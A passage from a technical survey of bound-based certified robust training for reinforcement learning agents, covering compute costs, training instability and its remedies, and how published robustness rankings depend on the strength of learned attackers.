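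Advis also has a faster version, which took 0.87 hours, less than plain PPO. It runs five copies of the environment in parallel where the other robust methods run two, so it has larger batches and makes fewer updates for the same number of steps. Without the bounds and the adversarial loss, its optimisation would take about 0.40 hours, so plain PPO with the same batches would probably finish in about 0.65 hours, still faster than the robust version. The 1.67-hour version, which took 42 per cent longer than PPO, is the fairer comparison, but the published robustness scores are for the five-environment version.

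The measurements cover one robot and one implementation. PPO and SA collect experience in the same way, yet PPO took 0.25 hours to do so and SA took 0.38, so some of the gap between them comes from the set-up. The measurements also reverse an older result, in which Oikarinen and colleagues found that RADIAL-PPO with IBP took two thirds as long as SA-PPO with CROWN-IBP. In the 2026 table, RADIAL and SA spend similar time on bounds, which suggests that RADIAL's older advantage came from the type of bound.

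### What the saving depends on

The choice of bound affects training time less in practice than in theory. With ten output classes, CROWN-IBP could be ten times slower than IBP, but Zhang and colleagues found it 1.5 to 3.5 times slower. The slowdown is smaller because training uses the tighter bound only while the radius is rising, and because CROWN-IBP makes fuller use of the graphics card. The gap shrinks further on a shorter schedule. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reports that IBP with added regularisers took 12 to 23 per cent less time than CROWN-IBP when both trained for 160 epochs. Earlier work had trained for up to 2,000 epochs, so shortening the schedule saved far more time than changing the bound.

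The time saved depends on how many search steps the bound replaces. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) timed image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Methods that combine IBP with a one-step attack took slightly less time than five-step PGD, and ten-step PGD took almost twice as long as five-step. Replacing ten steps therefore saves about half the time, and replacing five saves almost nothing. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, counts passes through the network. By that count, such a combination should take about three times as long as standard training, or half as long as five-step PGD, so counting passes seems to underestimate the time a bound takes.

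Adversarial searches against agents may also get shorter. Andam and colleagues tested power iteration, which estimates the most damaging direction from a single gradient, on a robot policy. One step came closer to the worst case than ten steps of SGLD, the noisy gradient search that SA uses. If one step is enough, as in the break-even calculation for skipping searches, using a bound would save almost no computation.

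*CTBENCH* also gives measured times for classifiers, converted here to hours. The last column shows the time needed to certify the CROWN-IBP network after training.

| Images and radius | PGD training | CROWN-IBP training | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 17.8 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
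| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28 | 56 | 3.6 |

CROWN-IBP takes a third of PGD's time in one row and twice PGD's time in another, so a saving measured on one task is weak evidence of a saving on the next. CROWN-IBP did worst on TinyImageNet, which has the largest images and the most classes.

With plain IBP, the overhead varies less. On ProcGen, where the network is much larger than the ones for Atari, Oikarinen and colleagues took about 8 hours to train a RADIAL agent and 4 to train an ordinary one. With A3C, 20 million ordinary steps and 10 million RADIAL steps each took about 4 hours. The overhead on HalfCheetah, which uses a tiny network, is also nearly a factor of two. This makes sense because IBP's computation grows in proportion to that of an ordinary forward pass, while full linear relaxation's does not.

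Input size affects the savings mostly by changing how much computation the alternative to bounds needs. An ATLA attacker has to output 17 numbers per step for HalfCheetah and 7,056 for an 84 by 84 image, while IBP takes about two forward passes for either. Bounds should therefore save the most computation on images. Liang and colleagues left ATLA out of their image-based DQN comparison because alternating training can take a lot of computation there.

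### The runs that a timing leaves out

The time for one training run excludes the search for good settings, including the weight on the robust loss, which Andam and colleagues rank among the most important. Their search for the HalfCheetah comparison covered 72 combinations for SA and 324 for WocaR-RL, if the learning rates varied independently. At the measured speeds, running each combination once takes about 160 hours for SA and 810 for WocaR-RL, a fivefold difference, although the time for a single run differs by only 14 per cent. Andam and colleagues propose adjusting the weight automatically during training, which shrinks the search, but someone still has to choose how much lost return to allow.

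Curriculum methods also multiply the computation by training over many runs. Each of Wu and Vorobeychik's DQN runs took about 12 hours on one graphics card, and one version of their curriculum used 66 runs to produce a Pong agent, for a total of 792 hours, or 33 days. Versions built on RADIAL, which uses a bound-based loss, took between 4 and 29 runs, saving many more hours than any faster update could.

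### The cost of checking the finished agent

Andam and colleagues spent about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment attacking agents trained with six methods, or about 1,382 per method, not counting the search for training settings. Training took between 1.67 and 4.57 hours per agent in the comparable runs, so the evaluation took roughly 300 to 800 times as many hours. The ratio is approximate because it compares CPU-hours with elapsed time.

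The computation goes into the 2,328 learned attackers per agent, which take about 36 minutes each on average. Of these, 1,296 are PA-AD attackers and 600 are SA-RL attackers, each trained for 2 million steps, the same as the agent. The other 432 train for up to 1 million steps and use Robust SARSA, which learns an action-value network for the agent and follows its gradient. In total, the attackers train on more than 4 billion environment steps, about 2,000 times as many as the agent. Each attack then runs for 1,000 test episodes.

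When testing is included, the choice of training method hardly changes the total compute. Switching from PA-ATLA to SA saves 2.4 hours, less than 0.2 per cent of the combined compute time for training and testing one agent. The saving is a larger share when testing is lighter, but even the 230 learned attackers that Liang and colleagues used per robot agent would take about 140 CPU-hours at the same average rate. On Atari, one PA-AD attacker trains for 5 million frames, nearly as many as the agent's own 6 million.

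Trying fewer attackers saves time but makes the agent look safer than it is. Andam and colleagues tested whether random searches of 7 to 56 settings could find strong Robust SARSA attacks against PA-ATLA agents, compared with a full grid of 144. None of the random searches beat the grid, although the larger ones came close. A small first round of attacks helps to discard bad agents. Andam and colleagues ran 20 randomly chosen attackers against each candidate agent, then ran the full set only against the agents that remained.

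Bounds could reduce this computation for agents with discrete actions. Greedy Worst-Case Reward needs only one set of bounds per step of a single run. But it can miss the worst case, and it doesn't apply to the robots, where learned attackers need the most computation.

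## What makes training with bounds unstable, and the remedies

Published training times are for runs that worked, but many runs with bounds fail. The score collapses, or the agent settles on a policy that hardly responds to its observations, and training has to start again with other settings. Four causes account for most of these failures: early bounds can be so loose that they outweigh the reward, a constant policy is easy to certify, the training targets change with the policy, and the weight on the robust loss is hard to set.

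### Bounds that drown out the reward

IBP widens its intervals at every layer, and *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* calculates how much in an untrained network. A layer with $n$ inputs multiplies the width by about $\frac{n}{2}\mathbb{E}|W|$, where $\mathbb{E}|W|$ is the mean absolute weight. With a common default initialization, this factor is $\sqrt{n}/4$, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs.

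By the same formula, a radius of 1/255 grows into intervals about 170 wide at the output of the standard Atari network, which has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. Training clips each reward to between −1 and 1, so a penalty on the squared half-width would be about 7,000 times the squared error from missing a reward of 1. Gradient descent would then do little except narrow the intervals.

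The usual remedy is to start with a radius of zero and raise it slowly. Interval width is roughly proportional to the radius, so the bounds hardly affect the loss at first. The slow increase gives training time to adjust the weights and keep the intervals narrow. Zhang and colleagues raised the radius linearly over the first three quarters of PPO training, then held it constant. Li and colleagues raised it over the first 4 million of 4.5 million DQN steps.

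Raising the perturbation radius suddenly can destabilize training. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) tested schedules for raising it on image classifiers pretrained without attacks. When the radius jumped from zero to its full value, accuracy usually fell back to its starting level and never recovered. The best schedule waited a while before raising the radius, and a steady rise from the first epoch did nearly as well.

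Better starting weights can shorten the warmup. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$ makes the widening factor exactly 1. With this and two other changes, *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* reached a verified error of 65.03 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in only 160 epochs.

Starting from a trained agent solves a different problem, because the SA penalty needs an agent whose choices are already reasonable. The highest-scoring agent isn't always the best one to start from, though. On RoadRunner, Wu and Vorobeychik got better results by starting from an older RADIAL agent than from the highest-scoring version. In another RoadRunner run, they had to cut the learning rate a thousandfold to keep further training from ruining the agent's normal score.

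### A constant policy is easy to certify

A ReLU that outputs zero for every observation in the box has an interval of width zero. IBP training therefore favours such "dead" units, and *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* found that increasing the radius over a shorter period makes this worse. If every unit in the last hidden layer is dead, the network gives the same action values for every screen, so the bounds certify every state at any radius.

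Ignoring the observations can be the right response to an attack. In the three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, acting at random still achieves half of the maximum possible value under any attack. An agent that learns to ignore its input may therefore have found a reasonable policy for a badly posed problem, in which the attacker can make any state look like one that needs a different action.

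For classifiers, the short-warmup paper also helps keep units active with batch normalisation, which recentres each layer's intervals around zero, and a penalty that balances active and dead units. In reinforcement learning, the main protection is the ordinary loss, which penalises a policy that ignores useful information. Wu and Vorobeychik also repeat a training stage if the agent's score without an attack falls below a set threshold, because they found that a large fall in this score often comes with a fall in robustness.

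### Targets that move with the policy

Unlike a classifier, which trains on fixed labels, a DQN network chooses the actions, supplies the "correct" action for the robust loss and, through a slightly outdated copy of itself, sets the targets for its own value estimates. A change made for robustness can therefore spread to states where no attack was possible.

In the two-action network, with values of 1.3 and 0.7, the SA penalty with a floor of 1 pushes the values apart. If this raises the first value to 1.7, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the target for the preceding state rises by about 0.4, although the agent hasn't earned any more reward. The lagging copy delays the increase but doesn't prevent it.

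*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) introduces RS-DQN, which divides training between two networks. A Q-network trains with the ordinary loss on unaltered observations. A student network plays the game, fills the replay buffer and learns to copy the Q-network's preferred action. The robust loss applies only to the student, so this loss can't directly distort the Q-network's values. The student trains either on observations altered by PGD or on interval bounds over the whole box.

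For the interval version, the radius rises from zero to 1/255 between frame 500,000 and frame 4 million, and the weight on the bound rises with it. The table compares the student with a plain DQN agent. The last column gives the average radius, in units of 1/255, within which interval bounds certify the student's action. For the plain agent, this average was at most 0.001.

| Game | Plain DQN score | RS-DQN score | Certified radius, RS-DQN |
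|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 32.5 | 2.03 |
| BankHeist | 222 | 154 | 1.37 |
| Pong | 20.2 | 5.1 | 1.08 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 90.5 | 1.38 |
| RoadRunner | 9,407 | 5,167 | 1.23 |

Fischer and colleagues call the scores "similar but slightly lower", which is true of Freeway and Boxing but not of Pong or RoadRunner. The comparison favours the plain agent, since they kept its best snapshot but the student's last one. Both agents are also weak, as later papers report about 1,300 for plain DQN on BankHeist. The student trained on one-step attacks kept more of its score on Pong, where it scored 16.7 without an attack and 15.9 under a four-step attack.

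The split doesn't separate the networks completely. The Q-network learns only from what the student does, so an overly cautious student gives it poor data. Fischer and colleagues rely on exploration to prevent this, and they multiply the exploration noise by four because the student lags behind the Q-network. CAMP later used a similar split.

### Curricula that wait for the agent

A fixed schedule raises the radius whether or not the agent is ready. Wu and Vorobeychik instead treat each radius as a stage that the agent has to pass. Their method, bootstrapped opportunistic curriculum learning (BCL), steps through radii 1/255 apart:

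1. Start from the best agent so far and train it several times at the next radius, raising the radius gradually within each run.
2. Give each run a score, which is its normal reward plus the average of its attacked rewards at the current and previous radius. Keep the best run.
3. Test that agent at larger radii. If it already copes with some of them, skip to the first one where it fails.

The conservative version leaves out the third step. A naive curriculum trains once at each radius and moves on to the next whatever the result, so one bad run spoils every later stage. The table gives scores under the most damaging of four attacks. All the methods in it except the RADIAL ones train on one-step attacks.

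| Training | Pong, 20/255 | Freeway, 15/255 | BankHeist, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | −20.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive curriculum | −21.0 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Naive curriculum with RADIAL | −21.0 | 11.6 | 9 |
| Conservative BCL | 21.0 | 21.6 | 251 |
| BCL with skipping | 20.9 | 25.9 | 587 |
| BCL with RADIAL | −20.9 | 25.9 | 229 |
| BCL with RADIAL, then attacks | not run | not run | 962 |

Most of the robustness gain comes from choosing the best of several runs. On Pong, conservative BCL kept a perfect score even at 25/255, while RADIAL on its own failed at 5/255. Skipping mainly saves time, and its effect on robustness is mixed. On BankHeist it helped at 15/255 but hurt at 10/255, where it scored 664 against the conservative version's 989. RoadRunner is an exception, because the naive RADIAL curriculum matched conservative BCL with attacks at 15/255 (6,350 against 6,335).

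The method needs many runs and score thresholds set by hand for each game, and the four attacks include no learned adversary. Designing the network to limit how fast its outputs can change may work better on some games. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) takes this approach, and its agent scored 32,433 on RoadRunner at 20/255, compared with 25,325 for the BCL agent trained with RADIAL and then with attacks.

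*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) automates the pacing for a related problem, in which the environment's behaviour is uncertain rather than the observations. It widens the set of possible environments based on the agent's progress and an estimate of how much return the agent would lose by becoming more robust.

### When the ordinary best policy is already robust

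Li and colleagues argue that robustness usually doesn't compete with reward, contrary to the assumption behind all these remedies. They argue that the instability comes from robust losses that pull the agent away from the best policy.

Their argument relies on a consistency assumption that, for every state $s$, each observation in $B(s)$ is itself a state with the same optimal action as $s$. Under this assumption, an agent that follows the optimal policy takes the right action whatever the attacker reports, so its return under attack equals its normal return. No policy can do better under attack than the best possible normal return, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the best robust policy. Zhang and colleagues' three-state example violates the assumption, because the attacker there can report a state whose optimal action is different.

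Li and colleagues prove that the assumption fails only near ties between actions and near some rare discontinuities. They put the size of the exceptional set at around $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, which would be negligible for images.

That estimate looks too small. Suppose the two-action network's values were the true optimal ones and the states were spread evenly over the unit square. The actions tie along the line $x_1 - x_2 = 0.1$, and the attacker can shift $x_1 - x_2$ by up to $2\epsilon$, so the assumption fails in a strip around that line. The strip covers 28 per cent of the square when $\epsilon = 0.08$ and 3.6 per cent when $\epsilon = 0.01$. Its area shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, not $\epsilon^2$, because the ties form a line rather than isolated points.

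### Why the largest error matters

Ordinary DQN doesn't become robust as it approaches the optimal policy, although it should if that policy is robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way DQN measures its error. DQN minimises the Bellman error, the gap between $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and its target, averaged over the states it visits.

Even when a network's average error is small, almost every state can have a successful attack nearby. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, the attacker can shift it by up to 0.01, and the network prefers the wrong action in 100 evenly spaced slices, each a millionth wide. The network is then wrong in only 0.01 per cent of states, but every state has a bad slice within the attacker's reach. Limiting the largest error rules this out, because a small error can change the preferred action only where two actions are nearly tied. Limiting the largest Bellman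 error also limits the largest error in the action values, but only loosely. At a discount factor of 0.99, the largest error in the action values can be 100 times the largest Bellman error.

CAR-DQN can't compute the largest error over all states, so it approximates it within each training batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\ell_i,\qquad \ell_i = \max_{\hat s \in B(s_i)}\left|\,y_i - Q_\theta(\hat s, a_i)\,\right|,\qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}.$$

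Here $y_i$ is the ordinary DQN target, and either PGD or IBP approximates the maximum. For three samples with errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the softmax weights $\alpha_i$ are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.49 at $\lambda = 1$, while at $\lambda = 0.1$ the worst sample gets 99 per cent of the weight. On RoadRunner, results were similar for any $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10. When training used only the worst sample, IBP could certify 0.7 per cent of the agent's actions, compared with 94.7 per cent at $\lambda = 1$.

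The loss also contains a substitution that may cause instability. The correct target for an altered observation $\hat s$ is the one that would apply if the environment really were in $\hat s$. The agent never sees what would happen there, so the loss uses the target for the true state. Let $D$ be the largest difference this makes, weighted by how often each state and action occur. Li and colleagues prove that the true error lies between $|\mathcal{L}' - D|$ and $\mathcal{L}' + D$, where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the substituted loss taken over all states. If $D$ is 0.3, reducing $\mathcal{L}'$ from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the lower limit on the true error from 0 to 0.2. Reducing $\mathcal{L}'$ below $D$ may therefore increase the true error, although the inequality doesn't prove that it will.

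### CAR-DQN's results

The table compares the average scores of CAR-DQN and SA-DQN, first without an attack and then under ten-step PGD at 1/255. All the agents started from the same trained DQN agent. On Pong, every agent scored a perfect 21 with and without the attack.

| Game | SA-DQN, PGD | CAR-DQN, PGD | SA-DQN, relaxation | CAR-DQN, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.6 / 23.4 | 34.0 / 33.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
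| BankHeist | 1,249 / 966 | 1,307 / 1,243 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 1,356 / 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 33,380 / 20,482 | 49,700 / 43,286 | 46,372 / 44,960 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

CAR-DQN gains most when PGD solves the inner problem. Training took 14 hours with CAR-DQN, 12 with RADIAL and 27 with SA-DQN. Over five random seeds, CAR-DQN's scores with and without an attack rose together and stayed high. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN got worse on BankHeist as training went on, as did RADIAL on RoadRunner. Li and colleagues attribute these declines to robust losses that conflict with the ordinary loss and teach the agent worse actions. The curves fit that explanation, but the methods also differ in other ways.

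Li and colleagues also trained agents on the average error and the average squared error. On RoadRunner these agents scored 43,795 and 30,620 without an attack and zero under one. Both averages are taken over true states only, with no search of the box, so these results don't isolate the effect of using the largest error. In the test described earlier, CAR-DQN with equal weights for all samples still searched the box and scored 36,760 under attack. Most of the gain on RoadRunner therefore comes from training on the worst case within each box, and the weighting across samples adds less.

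### The extension to PPO

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, extend the argument to algorithms that train a policy directly. They compare probability distributions over actions instead of action values, using a distance such as the KL divergence. Ordinary policy training controls the average of this distance over states, which again can be small even when the policy behaves badly in small regions of states. Their algorithm, CAR-PPO, instead follows an approximate gradient of the largest distance. They also drop the consistency assumption and define a new decision process in which the attacker can report only observations with the same optimal action. This makes the mathematics neater but leaves the restriction on the attacker unchanged.

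The theory assumes a finite set of actions, but the experiments include simulated robots with continuous ones. A robot's best joint force usually changes slightly when its position does, so two neighbouring states rarely have exactly the same optimal action. The consistency condition would then fail for most robot states, though often by too little to matter. Good results on robots would be evidence for CAR-PPO as a training method but not for the theorem behind it.

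### A weight that adjusts itself

Zhang and colleagues tried six weights on the robust term of SA-PPO, from 0.003 to 1. If the weight is too low, the agent stays fragile, and if it is too high, the agent stops learning the task. The right value can also change during training as the bounds tighten.

The self-adjusting weight from Andam and colleagues, mentioned earlier, belongs to a family of methods called RaC (robustness as a constraint), which solve

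$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \left[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\left(C(\pi) - \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|\right)\right],$$

where $C(\pi)$ is an upper bound on the lost return, $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the tolerated fraction. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial take $C$ from the performance-gap bounds described earlier. After each batch, $\lambda$ changes in proportion to the gap between $C$ and the limit. With a return of 5,000 and a tolerance of 20 per cent, the limit is 1,000, so an estimated loss of 1,400 raises the weight and one of 800 lowers it. A fixed weight is the special case in which $\lambda$ never moves.

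The bounds contain constants so large that they would outweigh the reward. Andam and colleagues estimate these constants from the largest rewards and advantages in the current batch, and rescale the robust gradient to the same length as the reward gradient before applying $\lambda$. The rescaling adds about 19 minutes to a two-hour run for RaC-SA. They also drop the terms that measure how far the policy moves in one update and rely on PPO's clipping to limit that movement. Training is more stable as a result, but the constraint no longer guarantees that the limit holds.

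Even with the dropped terms, the limit would be hard to meet. At a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 20 per cent would allow the attack to change the action probabilities by at most about 0.001 on average. For the one-joint robot from earlier, the mean action could move by only 0.001. The estimated loss probably stays above the limit for much of training, in which case $\lambda$ mostly rises, much as it would on a preset schedule, instead of adjusting up and down to keep the loss near the limit.

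The table shows the return under one learned attack, Robust SARSA, at three tolerances.

| Task and method | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

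A tolerance of 20 per cent is the safest choice, since it never fails badly. The actual loss can exceed the tolerance, though. On Hopper, the RaC-Radial agent trained at 20 per cent lost 42 per cent of its normal return under this attack. The main results for RaC-SA match a different tolerance on each robot: 50 per cent on HalfCheetah, 20 on Hopper and 10 on Walker2d. RaC therefore still requires a search for a setting, but narrows it from a 300-fold range of weights to a fivefold range of tolerances.

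### The collapse of one-step adversarial training

Bounds can make training unstable, but in image classifiers they can also fix instability. One-step adversarial training avoids most of PGD's computation by following a single gradient to the edge of the box. It can suddenly suffer catastrophic overfitting, where the classifier still resists the one-step attack but its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero. A single gradient finds the worst point only if the loss is nearly linear across the box, and a network can lower its training loss by curving the loss surface so that the gradient points the wrong way.

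A verified bound doesn't use that gradient, so the network can't lower it by the same trick. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* combines the one-step loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ and the IBP loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$ as a product,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha},$$

and finds that this method, Exp-IBP, prevents the collapse in common test settings when someone tunes $\alpha$ for the purpose. In some of them it matched or beat five-step PGD. With shallower networks and longer training, IBP alone beat ten-step PGD at large radii on CIFAR-10.

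The product also makes the weight easier to choose. Suppose the one-step loss is 2 and the IBP loss is a million, as can happen early in training a deep network. A weighted sum with $\alpha = 0.1$ is about 100,000, and the one-step loss contributes almost nothing to it. With $\alpha = 10^{-5}$ the sum starts at 12, but by the time the IBP loss has fallen to 100, the bound adds only 0.001 and training stops tightening it. The product with $\alpha = 0.1$ falls from 7.4 to 3.0 over the same range, so it stays small while still responding to the bound. On an 18-layer classifier at 8/255, the weighted sum gave almost no certified accuracy, while the product reached nearly 20 per cent with IBP bounds.

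Agents face the same risk if they train on one-step attacks, as BCL does. Wu and Vorobeychik tested their agents with 30-step PGD and found no such collapse on Pong, where conservative BCL kept its perfect score. Their closest equivalent to the combined loss is training with RADIAL's bounds first and one-step attacks afterwards, which gave the best BankHeist score at 15/255. A product loss would be worth trying on agents because their bounds and rewards also differ greatly in scale.

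## How robust the trained agents are

An agent's score under a given attack is an upper bound on its score under the worst possible attack, so weak attacks make a defence look better than it is. Published robustness scores therefore depend on how hard the testers searched for an attack as well as how good the training was, and the same method can look excellent in one paper and useless in another.

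### How the attacker changes the result

Nakanishi and colleagues trained their adversaries with PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), a continuous-control algorithm that reuses stored experience. One of the agents they attacked, a PPO agent trained with the SA penalty on Walker2d, scored 4,323 without an attack.

| Attack on the Walker2d agent | Return |
|---|---|
| Largest change of action | 4,305 |
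| Gradient search against the critic | 4,162 |
| Robust SARSA | 4,097 |
| SA-RL, trained with PPO | 4,101 |
| PA-AD, trained with PPO | 3,967 |
| SA-RL, trained with SAC | 293 |
| PA-AD, trained with SAC | 281 |

The agent keeps less than 7 per cent of its return, but it would seem to keep 92 per cent if the last two rows were left out. But SAC isn't always the better choice for the attacker. On Hopper, the SA-trained agent kept a return of more than 3,200 against both SAC attackers, while SA-RL trained with PPO cut it to 1,528.

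Attackers also have settings, such as learning rates. To find out whether good settings carry over from one agent to another, Andam and colleagues trained agents with six defences and attacked each with PA-AD under 432 combinations of settings. For each defence they listed the strongest 5 per cent, about 22 combinations, and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on either. For example, two lists of 22 that share five combinations have a similarity of 5/39, or 0.13. The measured similarities were low. Someone who tunes an attacker against one agent and reuses it on others will therefore tend to overestimate how robust the others are.

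Averages over attackers can mislead too. Suppose one agent scores 4,000 against 99 attackers and 200 against the hundredth, while another scores 3,500 against all of them. The first has the higher mean, but a real attacker would use the hundredth attack. Andam and colleagues found this problem when comparing five trained agents. The agent with the highest mean and median scores did very badly against some attackers. They instead report the minimum score and the average score against the most damaging 1 to 10 per cent of attackers.

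### The September 2026 tests

The largest published test comes from two papers by Andam and colleagues, which use the same agents for the older methods. They trained PPO agents for 2 million steps each on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with attack radii of 0.15, 0.075 and 0.05 respectively. The policy networks had two layers of 64 units. Each agent faced 2,328 learned attackers, from 776 settings (432 for PA-AD, 200 for SA-RL and 144 for Robust SARSA) with three random seeds each. The papers report the average return over the middle half of each attack's 1,000 test episodes.

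The table gives the return without an attack and then the lowest return across the three kinds of attacker. Advis, RaC-SA, RaC-Radial and RaC-Mono are Andam and colleagues' own methods.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
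| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| RADIAL with SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL with SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
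| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

The ranking of the methods changes with the robot. RADIAL alone loses less than 1 per cent of its return on HalfCheetah and more than 80 per cent on Walker2d. RaC-SA is best on HalfCheetah, Advis on Hopper and RaC-Radial on Walker2d. The paper that introduces the RaC methods calls them the most robust in every environment, but it leaves out Advis, which beats all of them on Hopper.

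Adding the SA penalty to RADIAL helps a lot on Walker2d, but on Hopper the combination does slightly worse than SA alone. Under attack, every agent in the table scores below 1,600 on Hopper, less than half of what the best agents score there without an attack.

The figure of 401 makes SA look worse on Walker2d than it is. When results are averaged over the worst attackers, SA beats Advis as long as the average includes more than 2 per cent of all attackers, so a small group of attackers causes SA's worst results. Returns also vary widely between episodes. WocaR-RL's return of 185 has a standard deviation of 1,907, which would fit a robot that falls early in most episodes and walks normally in perhaps one in ten.

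Andam and colleagues also varied the radius, using only Robust SARSA attackers. On Walker2d, Advis scored 3,190 at a radius of 0.05, 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1, while SA scored 803, 410 and 107. Advis was ahead at every radius on all three robots, but on Hopper at 0.1 it led SA by only 37 points. With A3C in place of PPO, Advis, SA and RADIAL scored almost the same on Hopper, at 996, 992 and 955.

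### Reasons to doubt the ranking

The testers also invented the methods in four rows of the table, and several choices in the set-up favour the new methods. The older methods ran without some of the additions they were published with, such as the smoothness penalties in WocaR-RL and in the strongest ATLA agents. This is reasonable for measuring each idea separately, but it means the results for WocaR-RL, ATLA and PA-ATLA are not results for the published agents. Every agent also trained for 2 million steps, which is half of what RADIAL had on Hopper in earlier work.

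For each method, Andam and colleagues reported the agent that held up best against the full set of attackers, so the same attackers were used to choose the agents and to score them. This raises every score a little and favours methods with more settings to try. The listed options give at least 135 combinations for Advis, compared with 72 for SA. But the number of combinations can't be the main explanation for the differences between methods, because WocaR-RL had 324 and did worst on all three robots.

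A more serious gap is that all the SA-RL and PA-AD attackers were trained with PPO. On Walker2d, Nakanishi and colleagues found the SA agent's weakness only by switching to SAC, and the 1,896 PPO attackers in the 2026 tests might have missed it. The combined losses' high scores on Walker2d have not been tested against SAC attackers. Most of the low scores are more reliable, because one successful attack is enough to show that an agent is fragile.

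### Errors in the released code

Research code on this topic tends to reuse earlier code. WocaR-RL's code builds on ATLA's, which builds on SA's, so a mistake in SA's code can carry over to the other two.

Andam and colleagues found such a mistake in the noisy gradient search that SA uses, which needs its noise to move off the true state. The code scales this noise wrongly, so the noise almost disappears when the radius is small, as it is early in training. The search then hardly leaves its starting point, and the state appears safe. The error doesn't affect agents trained with verified bounds, which don't use this search. But it may have weakened earlier tests with the attack that looks for the largest change of action, because that attack solves the same problem.

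Andam and colleagues also report that RADIAL's code uses a different loss from the published one. If they describe the code correctly, the difference has no effect on training. The published loss uses the lowest probability of the action when the advantage is positive and the highest when it is negative. The code computes PPO's objective for the lowest, highest and current probabilities and takes the smallest result. This gives the same value, because PPO's objective never falls as the probability rises when the advantage is positive, and never increases when it is negative.

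The errors in WocaR-RL's code, described earlier, matter more. The code leaves out the state weights and computes its bounds at a radius far below the one used in the tests. The 2026 version corrects the radius, but it also runs on a newer release of the MuJoCo tasks, so its returns aren't strictly comparable with older ones.

### The same method in three tests

Three groups have tested SA and WocaR-RL against learned attackers: Liang and colleagues in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), Nakanishi and colleagues (2025), and Andam and colleagues (2026). The table gives the lowest return under any attack. The 2026 column for WocaR-RL uses the version with the SA penalty, which is closest to the published method.

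| Task | SA, 2022 | SA, 2025 | SA, 2026 | WocaR-RL, 2022 | WocaR-RL, 2025 | WocaR-RL with SA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,512 | 2,839 | 3,796 | 4,269 | 1,566 | 4,397 |
| Hopper | 856 | 1,528 | 1,129 | 2,390 | 1,575 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 1,042 | 281 | 401 | 2,722 | 3,791 | 4,444 |
| Ant | −1,296 | 3,196 | not run | 3,164 | −637 | not run |

The comparison is clear only on Walker2d, where WocaR-RL did much better than SA in all three tests. On Ant, one method failed in the 2022 tests and the other failed in the 2025 tests. The agents differed in more than their losses. In the 2025 tests, for example, the SA agents trained for 5 million steps on the three smaller robots and the WocaR-RL agents for 2 million. The attackers also differed, and chance presumably affected the results, because some agents trained with the same settings end up much more fragile than others.

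WocaR-RL's published scores therefore hold up on Walker2d, partly on HalfCheetah, and not on Hopper. There is less to compare for RADIAL because its original tests used only attacks that work one step at a time. Its scores against learned attackers were higher in the 2022 tests than in the 2026 tests on Hopper and Walker2d, and lower on HalfCheetah.

### Methods that do not need bounds

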